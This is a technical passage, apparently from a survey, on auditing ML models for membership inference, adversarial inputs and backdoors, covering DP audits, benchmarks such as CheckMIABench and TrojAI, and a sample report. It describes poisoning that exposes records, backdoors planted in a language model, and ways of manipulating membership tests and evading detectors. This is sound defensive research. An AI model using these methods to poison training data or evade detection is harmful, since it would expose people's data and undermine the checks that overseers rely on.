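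Combining attacks also adds false alarms, so a fair comparison must fix the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best single attack found 1.0% of members on CIFAR-10 and 4.2% on CIFAR-100. A combination of four attacks, with six runs of each, found up to 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.0% on CIFAR-100. An audit with one run of one attack can therefore understate leakage severalfold.

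This instability makes it hard for a developer to identify the most exposed records and remove them from a training set. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the lists of flagged records changed greatly between runs, but rankings by likelihood ratio were steadier. A developer would do better to average the rankings from several runs than to act on a single list.

### What an audit says about differential privacy

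Some developers train with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result. A training algorithm M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ S ) + δ

Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be the models on which an attack flags the record as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

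TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Suppose an attack finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

A tester can use this inequality to catch a false guarantee. With ε = 2, no attack can find more than about 0.74% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a developer claims ε = 2 but an attack finds 5%, and the gap is too large to be sampling error, then either the code has a bug or the privacy analysis is wrong. A low true positive rate doesn't confirm the guarantee, because the attack may have been weak.

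### One training run, or none

An early way to audit differential privacy was to train many models with and without a chosen record, which is too expensive for a large model. Newer audits need one training run. The auditor prepares many candidate records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, the auditor guesses which records went in and may abstain on the doubtful ones. If the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the expected share of correct guesses is at most

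e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For ε = 1 the limit is 73%, so 95 correct guesses out of 100 would be strong evidence that ε is larger than 1. The saving usually comes with a looser bound on ε.

Even this method requires control of the training data. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, consider an auditor who has a finished model, some known members, and non-members from a somewhat different source. They measure leakage by μ, the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as members and non-members. For a CIFAR-10 model, an audit with properly matched non-members gave a lower bound on μ of 0.76. When they used strongly brightened images as the non-members, the bound for the same model rose to 1.51. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, these bounds correspond to true positive rates of about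 1% and almost 6%.

To correct for this, they use the available non-members to learn how the score depends on an image's content, then predict the scores that properly matched non-members would have had. They subtract an allowance for the error in that prediction. The corrected bound for the brightened images was 0.42, which is lower than 0.76 but conservative. For a language model fine-tuned on scientific papers, with papers from three years later as non-members, the corrected bounds were 1.37 and 1.39, compared with 1.49 for properly matched non-members. Yang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the correction is valid under assumptions an auditor could check.

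### Language models and blind classifiers

Few testers can afford to pretrain even one large language model as a reference, so most attacks on these models use only the probability the target model assigns to each token of a text. The simplest applies the loss rule to the average loss over the tokens. The Zlib attack divides the text's log-probability by its compressed size, to avoid mistaking repetitive text for memorised text. Min-K uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a memorised text contains few tokens with very low probability.

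Attacks like these at first seemed to work well on WikiMIA, a benchmark that treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. But the newer articles mention different events and use different words. Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. This "blind" classifier never queried the language model, yet it far outperformed the best membership attack on the benchmark. High scores on WikiMIA are therefore not evidence that a model leaks information about its training data.

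Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, explain how a more careful design can fail too. Some benchmarks take members from a model's training set and non-members from its official validation set, after removing validation texts that overlap with the training data. If a rare document and its near-duplicate are both in the training set, deduplication removes one of them. If both are in the validation set, both stay, because nobody compared them with each other. The two sets then differ slightly in make-up, and on some splits of this type a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86. AUC is the chance that a random member ranks above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5.

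### Before and after a checkpoint

CheckMIABench, published in June 2026, takes a random split of members and non-members from the training process. Developers shuffle the training data before they start, and some publish the order along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the texts already used are members and those still to come are non-members. Because the order is random, the two groups have the same mix of dates, topics and styles.

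The main test used Pythia, a family of open models, at a checkpoint shortly before the end of the first pass through the training data. Blind classifiers scored AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so they detected no difference between members and non-members. Six published attacks, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, one attack identified 2.5% of members on the smallest model but only 0.6% on the largest.

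This is strong evidence that the earlier successes came from the benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that pretrained models are safe. The six attacks don't use reference models, and the average covers all kinds of text. Hayes and colleagues scaled LiRA up to language models with a billion parameters. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) summarise the outcome in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*: strong attacks can succeed, but their power is limited when the model sees each text only once.

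### Matching members to non-members

The checkpoint method needs published checkpoints and a known training order, and it covers only pretraining. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that instead matches members to non-members after the fact. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and covers three stages: pretraining, a later stage on selected high-quality data, and the final training on instructions and feedback.

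They first collect non-members from the same sources as the training data. They reject any text in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences also occur in the training data. They then search the training data for a set of members with the same number of texts, almost the same total length, and similar word frequencies. They also match dates and quality scores where these are available. Blind word-count classifiers scored between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine domains.

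Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, did best of the 15 that need no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68. The average for all 15 was 0.58. Attacks that learn from labelled examples did no better, and the strongest of them fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on types of text it hadn't trained on.

Results differed greatly between types of text, which the averages don't show. The more effective attacks had an AUC of 0.86 on curated maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. On the 32-billion-parameter model, Zlib reached 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The AUC was only 0.57 on ordinary web pages about mathematics, so the subject alone doesn't explain the result. Repetition doesn't explain it either, since one of the easily detected sets appeared only about 1.5 times on average in the training data.

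Shi and colleagues also built a version of the benchmark without the matching to measure the effect of the controls. Some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the loss rule's AUC rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31. A mismatched benchmark can therefore mask real leakage or suggest leakage that isn't there.

OLMo-Detect reports more leakage from pretraining than CheckMIABench does, with an AUC of 0.59 for Zlib against about 0.50. Differences in models and data may fully explain the gap. But matching controls only for what the researchers measured, whereas a random split also balances factors they didn't think of. For instance, the overlap filter removes non-members that contain common stock phrases but isn't applied to members. Stock phrases are easy for a model to predict, so this could make members look slightly more familiar. The blind classifiers'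 results are evidence against a large effect, but in most domains the classifiers were trained on only a few hundred texts. A small bias of this kind could explain the pretraining AUC of 0.59, but hardly the 0.99 on GSM8K.

Both benchmarks are too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. CheckMIABench uses 1,000 non-members per test, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.1%. Most domains in OLMo-Detect have fewer than 500 non-members.

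### Extraction and image generators

A generative model can also reveal the text of a training record, which is usually worse than revealing that the record was there. Attackers have done this by giving the model the start of a training passage, generating many continuations, and using membership scores to pick the one most likely to be from the training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from a public extraction contest, which may not be typical of training data. Choosing the most probable of 20 continuations recovered the exact text for 50.7% of the passages. More elaborate membership scores were at best marginally better than plain probability, and some did worse.

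Hayes and colleagues found that a text's vulnerability to membership inference doesn't directly correspond to its risk of extraction. A language model that passes a membership inference audit therefore still needs an extraction test.

Image generators need a different score but the same care in choosing members and non-members. A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise step by step, so a tester with enough access can use the model's error in removing noise from a given picture as the loss. If the members are older photographs and the non-members newer ones, a blind classifier may separate them as easily as it separates old and new Wikipedia articles. A tester can quickly check for this before any attack by training a blind classifier on the two sets of pictures.

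## Testing one model for all three threats and reporting the result

A model can be reported as passing an adversarial test, a backdoor scan and a membership audit and still be vulnerable to one of those threats in use, because the results may come from different versions of the model. Suppose a digit classifier leaks almost nothing about its training images but fails the adversarial test. The developer retrains it to resist adversarial inputs, and the new version passes. The membership result applies only to the old version, which won't be released, and the retraining may have changed how much the classifier leaks.

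### Robust training can expose members

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained image classifiers with six defences against adversarial inputs, and all six made membership easier to infer. The table shows how often a membership test was right before and after adversarial training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

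| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, original images | Adversarial training, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.43% | 74.89% | 75.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 28 by 28 pixels) | 57.12% | 58.32% | 64.49% |
| Yale faces | 55.85% | 61.69% | 68.83% |

For the last column, the tester first attacks each image with PGD, then guesses "member" if the model still assigns high confidence to the correct label. This works because robustness generalizes poorly to new images. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 96.08% of its training images correctly, but only 46.61% of test images. Guessing "member" whenever the attack fails would be right about 74.7% of the time.

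An auditor who repeated only the original membership test on Fashion-MNIST would have seen a rise of about one point and missed most of the new leakage. The membership test has to account for the defence, as an adaptive attack does.

These results are historical and limited. They are average accuracies, not the share of members found at a low false positive rate, and the testers chose the thresholds that gave the best score. The networks also fitted their training images almost perfectly.

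In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found a similar pattern for a related threat, attacks that reconstruct a recognisable face of someone in the training data. Across nine privacy defences and several ordinary training methods, the more robust models generally leaked more. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) linked adversarial inputs and membership inference directly, using the number of steps needed to find an adversarial input as a membership score.

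### Poisoned data can expose other people's records

An attacker who can add training data can make someone else's record easier to detect by membership inference. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did this by adding mislabelled copies of a target image. With eight copies, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) found 59% of targeted members on CIFAR-10, up from 7% with none, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

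Mislabelled copies of an image lower the model's confidence in the correct label, so a single correctly labelled original in the training set has a visible effect. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then be confident whether or not the original was included. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence was above 99.9% with or without the original. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% with the original and at most 2.4% without it.

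The increase was largest for the images that were hardest to detect. Among the hardest 5%, four copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. A low score on a clean training run therefore doesn't mean that a person's record is safe if an attacker later targets it.

In a second experiment, the attacker supplied half of the training data, all with the same label. This untargeted attack let the attacker find 16% of the other party's members, up from 9%.

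A backdoor scan would probably miss the targeted attack, since the attack uses no trigger that works on many inputs. A developer with the training data could look for near-identical images with conflicting labels. Exact matching isn't enough, because the attack still worked fairly well when the attacker had only a similar image.

### Overfitting and memorisation as shared causes

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, suggest that overfitting and memorisation underlie such side effects. Overfitting describes a model's average behaviour, while memorisation concerns a single record:

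mem(i) = P(right on record i, trained with it) − P(right on record i, trained without it)

If models get an unusual 7 right 95% of the time when they trained on it and 40% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.55.

Their survey of earlier studies includes these effects:

| Defence | Adversarial inputs | Poisoning and backdoors | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Harder, as intended | Poisoning can still work | Easier |
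| Removing outliers from the training data | Harder | Harder, as intended | Easier for some of the remaining records |
| Differential privacy | Often easier, but depends on settings | Mixed results | Harder, as intended |

Removing outliers can expose other people because the retrained model memorises their records instead. Differential privacy can leave training records closer to the boundary between classes, where a smaller change is enough to cause an error. It can also mask gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites evidence for and against the claim that private training reduces robustness.

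Duddu and colleagues predict an untested side effect by looking for a factor that the defence changes and the threat depends on. Adversarial training widens the difference between the model's behaviour on members and non-members, which makes membership inference easier. But it also moves most training records away from the decision boundary, which should make membership inference harder. The user has to judge which factor matters more, so the framework is better for explaining known results than for predicting new ones.

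### Private training against a backdoor

*AMULET*, the testing library by Waheed and colleagues, lets a tester measure these side effects. In one experiment, they poisoned the training data of a three-billion-parameter language model that classifies film reviews, then repeated the training with differential privacy to see whether it also stopped the backdoor.

| Poisoned records, of 67,349 | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 |
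|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training appeared to stop the backdoor with 67 poisoned records and to do nothing with 3,367, so testing only one of these amounts would be misleading. Waheed and colleagues explain that the privacy guarantee weakens as the number of coordinated records grows. At ε = 1, each extra record loosens the guarantee by a factor of about 2.7, so it is too weak to be useful long before 67 records. The protection at 67 records was measured against this attack, and the guarantee doesn't extend it to other attacks.

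Other side effects were small or inconsistent. For example, adversarial training had no clear effect on attempts to infer a person's race or sex. Waheed and colleagues don't report testing adversarial training against membership inference. The library can't yet combine two defences that both change training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy, although a developer worried about all three threats may want both.

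### Manipulating the membership test

The membership test can itself be attacked with small input changes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, reverse the usual adversarial search. Each step lowers the loss on the right label instead of raising it:

x′ ← Π( x′ − α · sign(m) )

Here m is a running average of the gradients. The loss rule with a threshold of 0.05 wrongly classifies a new image of a 7 as a training member if an invisible change to the image raises the model's probability for 7 from 0.90 to 0.99.

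Someone could make small changes to their pictures to support a false claim that a company trained on them. On CIFAR-10, changes of up to 4/255 per pixel raised LiRA's equal error rate from 36.70% to 41.85%. This is the rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, and guessing gives 50%. For models trained with privacy defences, the rate under manipulation was about 48% to 52%, partly because those defences had already weakened LiRA.

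Manipulated images tend to have unusually small gradients. A detector based on gradient size had an AUC of 0.91 with white-box access and about 0.82 with queries alone. When Gao and colleagues adapted the manipulation to avoid detection, it lost most of its effect on LiRA. The auditor's simplest protection is to get the original file from an independent source, because the manipulation requires access to the image before the test.

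That doesn't help if the attacker has changed the training data. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) replaced texts in a language model's fine-tuning data so that membership tests gave the wrong answer about a chosen text. The tests then did much worse than random guessing. Replacing a single text was enough to make a member look like a non-member.

### Repeating all three tests

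After adding any defence, testers should repeat all three tests on the exact model to be released. They should also repeat them after any later fine-tuning or compression, because both change the model. Recording a checksum of the weights file lets a reader confirm that all the results are for the same model.

Some defences don't change the model's weights. ONION, a defence in Waheed and colleagues' library, deletes suspicious words before the language model reads them, and it cut the backdoor's success rate to between 6.8% and 8.3%. If users get the model with this filter, a tester who queries it without the filter is testing a different system.

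Reference models for a membership audit need the same defence as the released model, and so do the clean and backdoored models used to evaluate a backdoor scanner. If a test leads to a change in the released model, the tester has to repeat all three tests.

### What the numbers permit a tester to say

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 permitted variants of an image at random and the model classifies them all correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under this kind of sampling is at most about 0.03%. For other sample sizes n, the limit is roughly 3/n.

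This puts no limit on an attacker who chooses inputs, because 0.03% of 10^965 variants is still more than 10^961.

Backdoor scans give much wider intervals because each model provides only one trial. A scanner that is right on 18 of 20 models has a measured accuracy of 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 99%. If its true accuracy were 68%, it would get 18 or more right only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, it would get 18 or fewer right about as rarely. If 10 of the models were clean and 10 backdoored, with one mistake in each group, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would be 0.3% to 45%.

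In a membership audit with 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that one non-member was misclassified as a member. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. With 10,000 non-members and ten false positives, it narrows to between 0.05% and 0.18%. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing tool, already reports LiRA results with 95% intervals. An interval over records does not measure how much the result would change if the developer retrained the model.

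If each of the three tests reports a 95% interval, the probability that all three intervals contain their true values can be as low as 85%. Using 98.3% intervals instead keeps that probability at 95% or higher.

Sampling error can raise or lower a result, but a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the images tested, and measured leakage is a lower bound on what a stronger attack could reveal. Waheed and colleagues ran two versions of LiRA on a deliberately overfitted model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the offline version identified 0.83% of members, no better than guessing, while the online version identified 2.70%.

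The difference can be much larger. For one defence against face reconstruction, Smith and colleagues raised the attack's success from 10.5% to 69.2% by changing its loss function and making its learning rate ten times higher. The result also depends on which classifier scores the reconstructed faces. On an adversarially trained model, one classifier recognised the right person in 43.0% of the faces, and another in 90.1% of the same faces.

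A backdoor scan that finds nothing doesn't give a bound of either kind. It is evidence only about the types of trigger the scanner can detect, and the scanner's detection rate was measured on other models.

### A sample report

All figures in this example are invented. It describes a digit classifier before and after adversarial training.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 7, after adversarial training; checksum matches the release file |
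| Data | 60,000 images split at random, half for training and half held out; 10,000 separate test images |
| Adversarial threat model | Any wrong digit; white-box access; each pixel changes by up to 0.3 |
| Adversarial search | AutoAttack and one adaptive attack on all test images |
| Backdoor threat model | Attacker controls up to 1% of training images; one patch of at most 5 by 5 pixels; one target digit |
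| Backdoor scan | Trigger inversion with white-box access and 500 clean images; alarm at a score above 2 |
| Scanner evaluation | 40 other adversarially trained models: flagged 18 of 20 backdoored and 1 of 20 clean |
| Membership threat model | Queries that return probabilities; access to similar data |
| Membership attack | LiRA with 64 adversarially trained reference models, on original or altered images, whichever worked better on the reference models |
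| Membership sample | 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members |
| Not tested | Rotated digits; triggers spread over the whole image; backdoors with several targets |

| Result | Before the defence | Release model | 95% interval for the release model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.7% to 99.1% |
| Robust accuracy | 0.0% | 88.4% | 87.8% to 89.0% |
| Highest scanner score | 1.2, no alarm | 1.6, no alarm | Detection rate 68% to 99%; false positive rate 0.1% to 25% |
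| Members found at 0.1% false positives | 0.6% | 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.4% |

The report could state its conclusions like this:

- The attacks fooled the release model on 11.6% of test images, counting images it already got wrong. A stronger attack may fool it on more.
- The scan found no small-patch backdoor with a single target. If one in 100 comparable models had such a backdoor, this result would lower the chance for this model from 1% to about 0.1%, or to 0.3% if the scanner's true detection rate is only 68%.
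- An attacker can identify at least about 2% of members at this false positive rate, more than three times as many as before the defence. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

The intervals for robust accuracy and membership inference cover only sampling error, not the possibility that the attacks are too weak. The extra leakage is probably acceptable in exchange for robustness if the training data are handwritten digits, but for medical scans the same figures might be a reason not to release the model.

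A reviewer should look for these faults:

- The three results come from different versions of the model, or from a model without the filters that users will get.
- The report doesn't state the attacker's limits, or it changes them between the test and the conclusion.
- The robust accuracy comes from random changes or from a fixed set of attacks, with no attempt to adapt them to the defence.
- The scanner's error rates come from models with a different architecture or without the same defence.
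- The report counts images as trials of a backdoor scanner, which makes a test on a handful of models look large.
- "No backdoor found" in the results becomes "no backdoor" in the summary.
- A scanner alarm counts as proof of tampering, although the trigger may be natural.
- The membership result is only an average, or its false positive rate rests on one or two records.
- Members and non-members come from different sources, or an interested party supplied the records.
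- The tester chose the threshold on the same records that produced the final score, and the report presents the result as what a real attacker could achieve.
- The report gives the best of several runs without saying how many there were.

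## What a shared benchmark across models would require

Test reports on different models can be impossible to compare, even when the testing was careful. In the sample report on the digit classifier, the tester measured the scanner's error rates on 40 models they had trained. Another tester would get different rates with 40 other models, and nobody could tell whether the scanners differed or only the models did. A shared benchmark removes that doubt by giving every tester the same models, limits and scoring rules.

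RobustBench ranks image classifiers, while the TrojAI programme ranked tests that detect backdoors. A benchmark for all three threats has to rank both models and tests, because a model's score means little until someone has measured how often the test is wrong.

### Requirements and the failures they prevent

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Common threat models, with numbers | Two teams compare "robustness" measured at different limits |
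| One interface with stated access levels | A scanner that reads the weights looks cleverer than one that can only send queries |
| Known ground truth, in several architectures and including generators | Nobody can tell a false alarm from a discovery, or a general method from one that suits a single architecture |
| Clean controls | A scanner that flags every model gets a perfect detection rate |
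| Separate scores for each threat | A gain in robustness hides a loss of privacy |
| Room for new adaptive attacks | Defences that stop only the listed attacks rise to the top |
| Hidden test models | Developers tune their methods to the answers |
| Compute limits | The team with the most hardware wins |
| Versions and a retirement rule | People compare scores from different editions, or keep using a task that every method solves |

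The labels "query" and "white-box" describe an attacker's access too coarsely. In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) also specified the attacker's data: part of the real training set, similar records from the same source, or no data. They tested five of the six combinations of access and data, leaving out the attacker with only queries and no data, who was unlikely to succeed. Real training records helped less than one might expect. An attack that inferred a personal attribute from face photographs was right 71.9% of the time with real training records and 72.6% with similar data.

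Equal access can also require rewriting the attacks. Only some membership attacks assume that the tester knows the true members, so Chen and colleagues built second versions where needed to compare all the attacks with and without that assumption.

Training the models yourself is the easiest way to get ground truth, but such models may not resemble the ones people use. For *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 image classifiers from the internet, covering 42 data sets. Their public CIFAR-100 models averaged 78.5% accuracy, against 69.0% for models in well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, flagged 20.9% of the public CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of those for house numbers as backdoored. The researchers assumed that these models were clean, and judged the alarms false after looking at the reconstructed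 triggers. They are probably right, but they can't be certain about models of unknown origin. A benchmark should measure detection rates on models its host has trained, and use public models as an extra check on false alarms.

For membership tests, an independent host should divide the records into members and non-members, because attack designers who make their own splits can bias the results. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), which draws on a NIST challenge with genomic data, points out that most studies rely on splits made by their own authors.

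A shared benchmark needs separate scores for generative models. Chen and colleagues note that membership measures for language models use whole sequences of text, while those for classifiers use the probability of one label, so a single ranking of both would be meaningless. The benchmark's host also has to fix a judge for generated answers that have no single right version, and publish the judge's error rates.

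A compute limit has to cover everything a method uses, including queries, reference models and processor time. Results at two or three budgets would be more useful than results at one, because LiRA's ranking depends heavily on the number of reference models.

### What existing suites cover

Most existing suites test for only one threat. BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences for image classifiers, and BackdoorLLM is a similar collection for language models. MIBench covers membership inference under standardised conditions, but Chen and colleagues say that it varies only data-related factors.

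| Suite | Threats | Source of ground truth | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Adversarial inputs | Labels of standard test images | Other threats; hidden tests |
| BackdoorBench | Backdoors in image classifiers | Backdoors that researchers plant | Other threats; hidden models |
| BackdoorLLM | Backdoors in language models | Backdoors that researchers plant | Other threats; hidden models |
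| MIBench | Membership inference | Known training sets | Other threats; changes to the model or its training |
| ML-Doctor | Membership inference, model stealing and two other attacks on privacy | Known training sets | Adversarial inputs; backdoors |
| SecurityNet | Membership inference, model stealing, false alarms in backdoor detection | Public data sets; models presumed clean | Backdoored models; a full test of adversarial inputs |
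| TrojAI | Backdoors in many kinds of model | Models that NIST trained | Other threats |

RobustBench does best on new attacks, since it accepts outside evaluations that lower a model's score. Its standard attack and test images are public, though, so a developer can check a defence against them as often as they like. ML-Doctor has the clearest grid of access levels. Zhang and colleagues offer the widest range of architectures (220), but they deliberately left out backdoored models, so their collection can measure a scanner's false alarms but not its detection rate. TrojAI comes closest to meeting the requirements for hidden models and known ground truth, and its design is worth copying closely.

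### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task and models. A round worked like this:

1. NIST's team trained a set of models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and divided the set into training, test and holdout models.
2. They published the training models and kept the others secret.
3. A research team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a single file called a container, and uploaded it.
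4. NIST ran the container on each hidden test model, on a virtual machine without a network connection. For each model, the detector returned a probability that it had a backdoor.
5. A public leaderboard showed the score, while the logs went only to the team that had submitted the detector.
6. NIST ran selected detectors on the holdout models to check for overfitting.

Teams could submit about every 12 hours. A small practice server let them find software errors before the real run.

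Reese and colleagues decided against having NIST send the test models to the teams and ask for answers, because people could then have studied the models by hand, and the programme wanted automatic detectors. The official test also required each container both to judge a model and to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models, so the detector could still be used after the round it was built for.

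Over the whole programme, the team produced 19,264 models with up to nine billion parameters each. It set aside another 28,235 that were surplus or had missed the accuracy criteria. Even so, the hidden sets cover a tiny part of what an attacker could do. For the February 2021 image round, the analysts estimated that the controllable settings allowed about 900 million different models, but they had about 300 to analyse.

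The rounds with language models were far smaller. The one from April 2024 had 12 training models and 12 test models. If six of the test models were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. This is another reason to be cautious about the perfect score in that round.

NIST also changed the scoring. The early rounds used cross-entropy, which for a clean model is −log(1 − p), where p is the detector's probability of a backdoor. The loss on a clean model is 0.92 for an answer of 0.6, 4.61 for 0.99 and infinite for 1, although all three answers give the same wrong verdict. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. The programme eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. Testers need an alarm threshold as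 well as a ranking, so a new benchmark should also report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

Two features of the models made the detectors' task easier than it might be in practice. First, the team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial inputs, so that ordinary weaknesses would not look like backdoors. Public models are not prepared this way, which may partly explain why Neural Cleanse raised so many alarms on them. Second, all the language models were fine-tuned versions of public ones. Their weights stay close to the originals, so a detector that compares the two has less to search through than it would with a model trained from scratch.

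### Detectors that overfit

Reese and colleagues checked detectors for overfitting, which means memorising the models they have seen, and over-specialisation, which means working only on the round they were designed for.

Detectors from the February 2021 image round were run on the training, test and holdout models to look for overfitting. Memorising the public training models would make the training score better than the test score. Learning about the hidden test models through repeated submissions would make the test score better than the holdout score. There was often a gap between training and test scores, but test scores were not clearly better than holdout scores.

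One team's submissions show how this developed. Its first detector did badly on all the models. The next three did very well on the training models but badly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse than those three on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and it was the first to beat the round's target. Anyone who saw only the training scores would have picked one of the three overfitted versions.

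Over-specialisation was harder to fix. The analysts ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. A detector from the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August and February. One team's detectors generalised better with each round, but another team's final detectors still failed on the earlier models. These failures came from changes much smaller than a switch from images to text.

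To address this sort of problem, NIST released fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored model. A detector can't memorise much from two models. This setup is also closer to that of a tester who has only a few examples to calibrate a scanner.

### Attacks in combination

None of the suites above tests combined attacks, such as poisoning the training data to expose somebody else's record. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, March 2026) calls the lack of unified benchmarks for such attacks a major gap. It recommends running attacks together or one after another, with at least one attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. It also recommends scoring the worst result, the loss of usefulness, and how much one attack strengthens another.

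The last of these needs a baseline:

amplification = (success of attack B after attack A) − (success of attack B alone)

In the *Truth Serum* experiment, for example, poisoning raised the success of membership inference from 7% to 59%, an amplification of 52 percentage points.

Wang and Luan's own demonstration lacks this baseline. They attacked a classifier of tissue images in four stages: removing watermarks from the data, poisoning the training set, copying the model through queries, and reconstructing training images. Adding 50 poisoned images lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.64% to 85.72%, and the best copy reached 36.32%. They don't report how well copying works on an unpoisoned classifier, so we can't tell whether poisoning helped or hindered it. The poisoning was meant to change the classifier's answer for one chosen image without affecting overall accuracy, but they report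 only overall accuracy. A benchmark of combined attacks has to define success separately for each stage.

No later benchmark seems to have filled the gap. *MLS-Bench* (May 2026) includes separate tasks on adversarial training, filtering poisoned examples and protecting against membership inference, but it measures how well AI systems can improve machine learning methods, not how well one model withstands all three threats. The library by Waheed and colleagues has attacks for all three, but its users choose the models and limits.

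### A design that reuses clean models

Training the models is the main expense, and some of them can be used for several purposes. For example, a benchmark with three architectures and two image data sets has six combinations, and the host trains 64 clean models for each. The host chooses each model's training set by tossing a coin for every record, so each model trains on a random half of the data.

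The host then trains a backdoored twin of each clean model, using the same records and random starting point but adding a trigger to some of the images. Sixty-four twins are enough for eight kinds of backdoor with eight models each. Before accepting a twin, the host checks that its trigger works. Using twins reduces the accidental differences between clean and poisoned networks. In the TESTRNN experiment, those differences were much larger than the effect of the trigger.

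The clean models serve as targets for adversarial attacks and as controls for backdoor scanners. They also serve to test membership inference. When one of them is the target, the other 63 are its reference models, and about half of those were trained on any given record.

Suppose a host without this scheme would train four target models for adversarial attacks, four for membership tests, and a separate set of 64 for each of the other tasks.

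| Models for one combination | Separate sets | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for adversarial attacks | 4 | The clean controls |
| Clean controls for scanners | 64 | 64 |
| Targets for membership tests | 4 | The clean controls |
| Reference models | 64 | The clean controls |
| Backdoored twins | 64 | 64 |
| Total | 200 | 128 |
| Total for six combinations | 1,200 | 768 |

Reuse cuts the number of models to train by 432, or 36%. If each model takes six minutes, as Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR networks did, this saves only about 43 hours on one machine. TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and at that rate reuse saves 2,160 to 4,320 hours. Reuse also improves the membership test, because each of the 64 models can serve as the target in turn. The host can then see how much the result varies between training runs, which would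 be hard to judge from four targets.

An independent coin toss should decide whether each record goes into each training set. Carlini and colleagues put every record in exactly half of the training sets, which suits a single study but is risky in a public benchmark. If each record is in exactly 32 of 64 training sets, anyone who has the lists of records for 63 of them can work out the last one. Publishing even 16 lists reveals some information, because a record that appears in 12 of them must be in 20 of the other 48, which makes its chance of being in any one of those 42% rather than 50%. With independent tosses, the published lists reveal nothing about the hidden ones. The drawback is that the number of reference models trained on a record varies, usually between 24 and 39 out of 63.

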